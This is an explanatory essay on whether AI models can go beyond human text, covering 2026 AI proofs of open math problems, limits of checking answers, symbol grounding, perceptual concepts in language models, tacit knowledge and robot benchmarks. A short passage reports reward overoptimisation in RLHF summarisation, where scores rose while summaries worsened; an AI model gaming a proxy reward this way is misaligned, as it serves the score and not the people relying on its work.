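On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines this work in detail. The model solved 63% of the 372 problems in full and special cases of another 27%. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did not mostly disprove statements by searching for exceptions. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more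 results on major math problems*). The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

The results include the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) also lists faster methods for multiplying whole numbers and computing the Fourier transform, which broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

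Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The hypothesis held that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* above zero, whatever the method. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October, in 14 million tokens of output and with no human input. OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result.

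This has no practical use so far. Szeider calculates, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that OpenAI's algorithm tries every choice unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. But it matters a great deal for the argument about imitation. Computer scientists had built a large body of work on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, and a model that only reproduced the view in its training data would have kept assuming it. Another of the October results answers a question in quantum computing that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, with the opposite answer to the one most specialists expected. These models corrected some errors that a whole field shared, which can't be done by averaging out individual mistakes, as the chess imitators did.

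The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spaced. It states that, apart from some simple exceptions, every input where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved that no such input has a real part above 7/8. That limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers the limit to roughly the square root of *x*. For *x* = 10¹⁶, the limit falls from about 100 trillion to about 100 million.

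Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). By Alpöge's account, retold in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is therefore better evidence of what a model can do unaided.

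*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that AI systems matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025. By December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which djbinder considers unprecedented in the history of science.

No corpus contained these proofs, because nobody had written them. So existing human knowledge does not limit what a language model can produce, at least in mathematics. Much of the material still came from the human literature. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from one of Sauer's own papers in the model's solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative" (quoted in Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). The October paper on the zeta function describes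 its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Other results look less familiar. Dana Moshkovitz, who spent much of a career on the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the conjecture's proof relies on a completely new and bizarre construction.

It is unclear how much of this came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI has said since 2024 that it uses the method to train its reasoning models, but the details it released with the October results cover the problems attempted, the computing power and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, not how it trained the model. The proofs are better evidence on whether human text sets a ceiling than on whether reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities. A model that solves one open problem in eleven might be using abilities that reinforcement learning created, or abilities that were already there after pretraining but too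 unreliable to use.

### Where checking is slow, costly or disputed

A proof in Lean is about as easy to score as a game of chess. The checker doesn't verify that the theorem is the one people care about, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, but an expert can compare a short statement with the original conjecture. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation and found that the Lean version correctly states a slightly weaker result, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

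Proofs in ordinary language already take more work to score. Experts who reviewed OpenAI's First Proof solutions thought five were correct, one fewer than the company had first claimed. They disagreed about one of Google DeepMind's solutions. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its new proofs and repaired 14. At that point, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean.

Being able to check answers quickly also helps after training. If only one in 10,000 attempts at a proof is right, a mathematician still gets a theorem as long as a program can find that attempt. But a doctor who receives 10,000 treatment plans gains little from the one excellent plan without a way to identify it. When answers can't be checked quickly, the first one has to be good, so pass@10,000 hardly matters compared with pass@1.

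Tests in the physical world also take time. For example, somebody could search for the lost recipe for limestone-based bricks by mixing and curing a brick from each candidate recipe and seeing how it weathers, but a workshop that tested 100 bricks a year would need a century to test 10,000. Developers can replace the workshop with a simulation or a model that predicts the results, but training then rewards any recipe the substitute scores highly, including recipes for bricks that would crumble in the rain.

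An early experiment on writing shows both the promise and the danger of such a substitute. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. There is no certain way to score a summary, and the researchers agreed on which of two was better only about 73% of the time. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons, trained a second model to predict them, and used its predictions as the scores for reinforcement learning.

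People preferred the resulting summaries to those by the posts' own writers 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated such summaries. Feedback therefore took a model past its human examples even though the judges often disagreed, but Reddit users' hasty summaries are an easy standard to beat. When the researchers pushed the training further, the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, until higher scores went with worse summaries. Chess programs don't have this problem because the definition of checkmate contains no errors to exploit.

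The mathematical results of 2026 show a similar contrast. The models became extremely good at producing correct proofs, which a computer can check, but not at making proofs easy for people to follow, which a computer can't check. Moshkovitz found that the Unique Games paper had many irrelevant citations and was impossible to read without AI help. Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its own manuscripts as a form of raw research data and reports that it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. This fits the view that training improves what developers can score, although it isn't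 a controlled comparison and the companies may simply have put little effort into readability.

Some work in other sciences can also be checked quickly with mathematics. In a physics project that Anthropic describes, researchers worked out by hand how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, scatter in a few small cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the enormous expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours, and the physicists verified it against known equations, without needing a particle accelerator experiment. But people had judged the case worth studying, partly from earlier papers, and no equation could have confirmed that judgment.

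First Proof makes the same point about mathematics. It says that most research consists of working out what the question is, rather than solving a problem that has already been stated precisely. Developers can't score a new question the way Lean scores a proof. It may take years to learn whether other researchers find the question useful, and they may never agree. Developers could still train models on experts' opinions of which questions look promising, but they would risk rewarding the questions that experts already like.

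## What can be learned about the world from words alone?

A program can check a proof without any information about how things look, feel or smell. Most everyday knowledge depends on such information, and a model that learns only from text has never handled a brick. Critics of language models draw three separate conclusions from this. Such a model may lack *experience* (it has never tasted a lime), *meaning* (the word "lime" in its answers doesn't refer to limes) or *ability* (it gets questions about limes wrong).

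A person can lack an experience without lacking the related knowledge or ability. A surgeon born unable to feel pain could still learn from patients and textbooks which operations hurt most and which drugs help. The argument that missing data makes AI less dangerous works only if the missing data limits what a model can do. A model that could do everything a dangerous system needs to do would be no safer because it had never tasted anything.

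### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the classic statement of the problem, Harnad (1990) argues that a system of symbols needs *grounding*, a connection to something other than more symbols, to have meaning of its own. Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, because they know what sorts of things people write about, but someone with no first language could never get started.

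Under Harnad's proposed solution, a learner can get a great deal from words once perception has grounded some of them. The learner needs the senses to pick out some basic categories, such as horses and stripes, and can then learn other words by description. Someone who knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes could recognise one at first sight.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was writing about the AI of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. A language model instead represents each word as a long list of numbers that it learns from how people use the word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a similar grounding problem still arises if the model learns only from text. Harnad agrees. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he says he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do, and suggests that regularities in language itself,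 which emerge only at enormous scale, help make up for ChatGPT's lack of direct grounding.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, used a story to apply the problem to language models. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus, which can't see either island, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

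The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in the same kinds of sentence as "mango" and "nail", and that B usually responded to such sentences with praise. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are, and can't help.

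Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. A corpus contains only the expressions. They conclude that no amount of text would let a learner recover the intentions, just as a model trained only on Java code, with no examples of what the programs do, couldn't learn to run a program.

Whether a model's words have meaning depends partly on how meaning is defined. *Understanding AI* (2024) applies several philosophical theories of meaning to language models and concludes that they do understand language, at least in an elementary way. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided" on the question. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* avoids the word "understanding" altogether, because critics use it for several different complaints.

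Bender and Koller also predicted that an octopus that had learned only patterns in text would eventually fail to reply convincingly, because people always have new things to talk about. When they described the bear emergency to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice about bears and can work out what short Java programs will print.

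Part of the reason is that real training data contains more than the octopus had. Code on GitHub often comes with unit tests, which specify the output a program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these, but thought that a developer would have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. In practice, pretraining favours using them, since a model can predict the number in a test more accurately if it has inferred what the program does. The octopus also listened to only two people, while the web contains the advice of park rangers, hunters and survivors of bear attacks. The amount of text has mattered a great deal for ability, though Bender and Koller may be right that it is irrelevant to meaning as they define it.

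### The four-year-old's data

In 2022, Browning and LeCun argued in *AI and the limits of language* that language is only one way of recording information, good at describing separate objects and how they are related but bad at describing irregular shapes, complex movement and brushwork. Similarly, a musical score and a recording hold different information about a piece, and neither gives a person the skill to play it. They granted that language models have some real understanding, but called it shallow. In their view, no amount of further training would bring a system that learns only from language close to human intelligence.

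Some of their examples are now out of date. They observed that models could explain long division without being able to do it, and could keep track of only about a paragraph of text. Models now handle very long documents and prove open conjectures. Their examples of physical skill, such as surfing, have held up better.

LeCun also supports this view with the comparison between a language model's training data and what a four-year-old has seen. An earlier version of the calculation, set out by Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, gave the child a huge lead. A four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours come to 57.6 million seconds. LeCun assumed a million nerve fibres from each eye, each carrying ten bytes a second:

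57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1,150 terabytes.

Ten trillion tokens of text at two bytes each come to only 20 terabytes, so LeCun said the child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. In the 2026 version of the comparison, the child no longer has more data than the models.

| | Earlier version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Flow through both optic nerves | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
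| Child's total by age four | 1,150 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
| Public text | 20 terabytes | 100 terabytes |
| Child's total compared with text | over 50 times as much | about the same |

The newer comparison assumes a tenth of the data flow per fibre and five times as much text. Even that flow may be too high, since estimates of what the optic nerves carry range from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, which would give a four-year-old between 7 and 72 terabytes. LeCun's conclusion didn't change. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he now finds the rough equality between the two amounts striking in itself, since a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text.

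A bigger problem is that bytes don't measure knowledge. At two megabytes a second, a child who lies in bed looking at the ceiling for two hours takes in about 15 gigabytes. That is about the size of all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text available for Dolma 3, at four bytes per token. LeCun agrees that video is far more redundant than text, but replies that this redundancy makes it possible to learn from video without labels. A learner can predict one part of a scene from another only if the two are related, so pure noise, which has no redundancy, would teach it nothing. This is a good reason to think that a child can learn a lot from looking, but also a reason not to count bytes, since a terabyte of street scenes can teach more than a terabyte of noise.

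A child who is blind from birth receives almost none of LeCun's 115 terabytes. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that such comparisons between models and people should include blind and deafblind people, and should count the images that models train on.

### What people who have never seen know about appearance

Studies of people born blind show that a person can learn a lot about appearance without seeing. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and they can reason about why an object has a certain colour.

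They also seem to represent some visual words much as sighted people do. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people judged the meanings of spoken words such as "flash" and "sparkle" during brain scans. The researchers found no especially large differences between the groups anywhere in the cortex. In sighted people, the words didn't raise activity in early visual areas above its resting level, so even sighted people may store the meanings of these words in a more abstract form. These results don't prove that the groups are the same, however, and other studies have found that colour words activate visual areas only in sighted people.

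Blind people's knowledge of appearance also has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about the colours of objects whose colour serves no purpose.

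Blind people share even some of the odd associations that sighted people make between the senses. Sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age do too, though less strongly.

Someone who learns about the world from words alone probably misses facts that sighted people rarely mention and that are hard to infer. People have reasons to tell a blind child that stop signs are red, but few people discuss whether a bear is bigger than a cow.

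This evidence counts against the idea that knowing about the visible world requires vision. It is less helpful for predicting what a text-only model can learn, because blind people have other senses. A blind person who has stroked a dog and walked around a table knows what size and shape are, and can use that knowledge to understand a description of an elephant. In Harnad's terms, a text-only model has no grounded words to build on, unlike a blind person, who has many.

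### How appearance gets into text

A text-only model learns from the writing of billions of people who could see. They describe sunsets as orange-red and unripe lemons as yellowish green, and hardly ever call anything reddish green. Their use of colour words depends on how the colours look, so a model that learns to predict those words might recover some of the structure of colour. *Understanding AI* argues more generally that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world.

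Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether text-only models represent the names of similar colours in similar ways. They used 330 coloured chips that people had labelled with 18 colour names, and placed the chips in CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They then compared this arrangement with the lists of numbers that represent the same 18 names in the models. Names of similar colours tended to be close together in the models too. The match was statistically significant, and it was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

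Models of that period were less reliable about the colours of actual things. RWS's *Two Shades of Color Analysis in Language Models* contrasts the finding about how colours relate to one another with work by Paik and colleagues, also from 2021, which found that text-only models often got the typical colours of objects wrong. The two findings are compatible, because people write about what is worth mentioning. A recipe may specify green bananas but seldom yellow ones. Bender and Koller make the same point about dogs, which writers rarely describe as four-legged even though most are. Text can therefore be a good guide to how colours relate to one another but not to which of them are most common.

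Knowing how colours relate to each other doesn't tell a model which colour each name refers to. Suppose a learner has worked out from text that six colours form a ring, in the order red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple. It then receives an unlabelled camera image of the same ring. There are 720 ways to match six names to six patches. Knowing the order rules out all but 12, since the learner can still turn the ring to any of six positions and flip it over. If somebody identifies the red patch, two possibilities remain, and identifying the orange patch as well leaves one. A learner that didn't know the order would need five of the six labels. So a model that has learned a lot about how concepts are related might need very little extra data to connect them to the world.

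Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, found evidence that models can learn from text how concepts relate to one another. They represented a small world as a grid typed out in text, with a mark at one position, and gave a model a few labelled examples of a concept such as "left". They then tested it on related concepts that the examples hadn't covered, such as "right". They ran similar tests with colours. GPT-2 and other small models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 often identified the new concepts correctly. Patel and Pavlick suggest that developers may be able to connect a text-trained model's concepts to the world with little data, instead of teaching it every concept from scratch. Their grids were themselves text, though, so the experiment shows that the model could match two sets of relations, but it didn't require the model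 to do the hard work of recognising objects in a camera image.

Marjieh and colleagues later looked beyond colour and direction, asking GPT models to judge how similar pairs of stimuli were across six kinds of perception, including pitch, loudness and taste. The models' judgments correlated with people's in all six, and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral that psychologists use to describe musical pitch. However, *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023) reports only partial success in extracting qualities such as taste from language models. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than models a hundred to a thousand times smaller that had been trained further.

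In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues tested whether language models and vision models judge the same things to be similar. If a vision model places a photograph of a heron near one of a stork, for example, a matching language model would place their captions near each other too. They found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the neighbours of its captions matched the neighbours of the photographs. They proposed that good models of all kinds are converging on a shared representation of the world. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which means that roughly one neighbour in six was the same, and they left open whether to call that strong agreement. Captions also leave out much of what is in a picture, because they describe what the photographer or editor noticed.

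### Where models' concepts differ from people's

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of concepts and found that text conveys some features far better than others. They used about 4,442 English words that people had already rated on 18 features. Seven were fairly abstract, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six concerned the senses, such as how strongly people experience it by smell. Five concerned movement, such as how much people experience it through actions of the legs or hands.

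The researchers had four models each rate the same words four times. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. The table shows the number of features on which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Training data | Abstract features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
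|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement, but their study can't distinguish between them. People may write less about how they move, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. Only the first would make this an ordinary shortage of text, which developers could reduce by collecting or commissioning more descriptions.

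These ratings measure how well a model predicts what people report about their experience. A model could underestimate how strongly people associate "football" with their legs and still have learned that players kick the ball. So a low score is evidence that the model's concept is unusual, but only weak evidence that the model will fail at a task.

All four models are also old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the models rated nouns on 14 features, including colour, taste and touch. Larger models agreed more closely with people's ratings, and the best model's correlation with those ratings came within about 0.1 of the correlation that people reach with each other.

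The same models did much worse when nobody told them which features to consider. The researchers gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations for each. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, such as emotions or word associations, and compared the mix of categories for each word with the mix in people's answers. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models listed associated words more often than people did and feelings less often, and they resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

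The people in that experiment responded to German words and the models to English translations, which could account for some of the gap. But a second experiment, with other words and categories, gave nearly the same result, 0.37 compared with 0.92. Larger models weren't reliably better at this task. In two of Google's Gemma 3 models, Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features that correspond to categories such as sensory or social experience. When they strengthened one of these features, the model listed more properties in that category.

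So the information is in the models, but they don't use it spontaneously as people do. Similarly, when models are asked about opinions or favourite foods, a specific question often brings out knowledge that a general one does not. This could matter if someone relies on a model to raise a concern nobody asked about, such as how frightened a patient will be, but it matters less when the question includes the relevant features.

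### What images, sound and video add

Besides the Java test, Bender and Koller proposed one in which a model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They expected the model to fail, but said their argument no longer applies once the data connects words to pictures. Many current models train on captioned images and can answer such questions.

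Images can also supply facts that writers leave out because they are obvious, such as the colour of a ripe banana. But it is hard to tell how much images improve a model's concepts in general. An earlier version of *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of 0.27 with people's, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4's. In the 2025 version, GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely tied to sight in people's ratings. The strength of that tie explained about 70% of the variation in gains across features from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

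The pattern suggests that images helped, but GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, which OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed. GPT-4 matched people on taste and on sensations inside the body, which photographs hardly show. Gemini was also trained on images but didn't match people on any of the senses. Marjieh and colleagues found no improvement specific to visual judgments in GPT-4. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models still differed from people in the properties they chose for abstract words, even when the models could take images as well as text.

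Video should add more than photographs, because it shows how things move and what happens when they collide. LeCun estimates that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube about every half hour, which is as long as a four-year-old has been awake. But video is hard to learn from, as LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A language model can assign a probability to each token in a finite list, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

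Suppose a ball is about to roll left or right off a ridge, with equal chances. A language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each. A program trained to predict each pixel's brightness with the smallest average squared error does best by predicting a half-faded ball on both sides, which never happens. With thousands of such uncertainties in every scene, the predicted image is blurry. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, converts each scene into a more abstract description that omits unpredictable details, then learns to predict the next description. Developers have to prevent the program from giving every scene the same description, because prediction would then be trivial. LeCun says video models from AMI can already detect when something physically impossible happens on screen.

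LeCun is therefore criticizing training on text and one way of learning from video. His criticism doesn't imply a permanent limit on AI. In the same interview, he says there is "no question" that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in every domain.

Cameras and microphones still miss a good deal. A video of someone lifting a box shows the bent knees and the red face, but not the weight. People have put billions of photographs and recordings online, but nothing equivalent for touch, smell, effort or pain, so models learn about these mostly from descriptions. Those descriptions can be surprisingly informative. When GPT-4 rated how strongly people experience things by touch, its ratings agreed with individual people's ratings at least as well as those people's ratings agreed with each other.

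Descriptions are less useful to someone who has to act on a sensation. A beginner can learn from a plumbing manual to tighten a nut by hand and then give it one more turn with a spanner, which replaces a feeling with a number. That works for a new fitting, but with an old, corroded one the plumber has to judge from the nut's resistance whether it is about to seal or crack, and neither the manual nor a video records how that feels.

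## Does missing physical and unwritten know-how limit what models can do?

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot fully put into words, such as a plumber's feel for a corroded nut. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and at twice the speed the same lean needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists know this rule, and memorising it is not enough to keep someone upright.

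Polanyi also observed that people can pick out a face among a thousand but can't say how. Computers now recognise faces too, because developers trained them on labelled photographs instead of looking for a rule. So a machine can learn a skill that nobody can explain, if it gets recordings of people using the skill or a chance to practise it.

Know-how is missing from web text for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. People could record some of it but haven't, such as how an office deals with a disputed invoice or what an engineer checks first when a machine stops. Bodily skill, such as balance and touch, involves movements and sensations that are hard to put into words. Local knowledge comes from being in a particular place. For example, the caretaker of a block of flats knows which valve sticks and which tenant to phone about a leak.

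### What robots can do now

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), a humanoid robot running the model picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It succeeded 96% of the time. A second model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

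This was a proof of concept, and *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) points out that Google didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line ran. The 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 trials or 960 in 1,000. If it is the rate for a single bracket, the robot would fill a kit of ten brackets correctly only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). Roboticists interviewed for the review *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) say that robots already picking goods commercially in warehouses are more than 99% reliable.

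General-purpose language models can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of models that nobody had prepared for the tasks. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

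OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Rivière and Denain describe a humanoid robot from the company Figure that can load and unload a dishwasher, add detergent and start the cycle, about 40% more slowly than a person. It handles plates and glasses but not cutlery, and Figure hasn't shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen. The language models failed at the same chore, but they had only five practice scenes to learn from, so their failure is weak evidence about how well they would do with more training.

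The table also includes results for two Google models and an Apple system. The Google results come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) and humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, and the Apple results come from 第一财经's *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026).

| Task | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting brackets on a car production line | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% |
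| Closing the lid of a toolbox | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Taking down a hanging mug | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% (earlier model: 29%) |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |
| Single tasks in unfamiliar real rooms | Apple's HALO | 91% |
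| Combinations of those tasks | Apple's HALO | 70% |
| Ten household and factory tasks, simulated | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% |

The two light-bulb results probably differ so much because screwing in a bulb requires lining up the threads, which people do largely by feel. Apple's robot has no sense of touch and relies on its camera. It does worse at tasks with a lot of contact when the camera can't see the object. The Apple team lists touch sensors as a future improvement.

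Longer jobs fail more often because each step is another chance to fail. If each of three steps works 91% of the time, all three work only 75% of the time (0.91³). Apple's robot did slightly worse, at 70%. When it had to duck under an obstacle, walk to a target and push a box, it succeeded in five of ten attempts.

Some of the remaining failures come from models' slow responses rather than from missing data. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 corrections a second, while a language model could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They therefore paused the simulation while the models worked. Even with these pauses, no model could make a humanoid stand up from the floor, and the best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks with a simulated arm. The same models did much better when they gave instructions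 to a separate, faster program that had already learned to walk or grasp.

A general-purpose model can still be useful for slower work. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports a test by the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 90% of its attempts at an object-selection task, at about $5 per attempt, while conventional control software succeeded in 30%.

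### How much movement data robots need

The web has no large archive of joint angles or fingertip pressure, so developers have to produce most of this data themselves. The usual method is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and movements. According to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*, Google trained Gemini Robotics 2 on a mix of teleoperation, video and simulation.

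Adding one skill or one new robot body to a trained model takes little data. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google adapted a smaller model to unfamiliar two-armed robots with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The company Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks in a "robot Olympics", which included unlocking a door with a key. But Rivière and Denain found that its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average.

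These hours add to a much larger amount of pretraining on text, images and earlier robot recordings. Simulation can supply more data, but it still needs human work. For Apple's system, people had to write the prompts and design key poses for each new physical task, and some movements came from videos of people or motion capture.

The total cost depends mainly on *transfer*, or whether a skill learned in one place works in another. Suppose an hour of teleoperation costs $50 for the operator and the robot, and each skill takes nine hours to record. Recording 10,000 skills would then cost $4.5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. If every skill had to be recorded separately in 100 kinds of building, the cost would rise to $450 million. Reaching 99% reliability might also take many times more data than reaching 52%.

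In February 2026, Rivière and Denain called transfer to new tasks and places the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations showed a robot doing one practised task in one place. One exception was a Physical Intelligence model that had learned from about 104 homes and could tidy bedrooms in homes it had never seen, although it often failed on the first try. Since then, Apple's robot has worked in six real rooms that nobody had scanned beforehand. Physical skill is therefore becoming less of a limit, at a price companies can pay, but touch and reliability are improving more slowly than movement.

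Robots can already acquire the physical know-how for a narrow task in a controlled setting. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% of the towels met the required quality. A home robot would also have to handle jeans, buttons and unpredictable household clutter.

### Fields with and without good records

Much professional know-how, like a plumber's manual skill, is missing from the web. The economist David Hugh-Jones, who writes as wyclif, argues in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025) that every job depends on some tacit knowledge, and that even mathematics has its tricks and rules of thumb. People need years to specialise, and Hugh-Jones expects AI to learn one field at a time too, because a good lawyer's tacit skills may not help much with medicine.

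Programming has the best records of any field. GitHub alone hosts over 500 million code repositories (刘劲 and 段磊, 2026). Many of them preserve every revision and the discussion around it, so a model can learn both the solution and how engineers reached it. A computer can also run the code to test it. In medicine, by contrast, a patient's file usually gives the doctor's conclusion but not the reasoning that ruled out other diseases, and the results of a treatment may take years to appear. Factories seldom record what an experienced engineer checks first or when they would risk keeping a faulty machine running.

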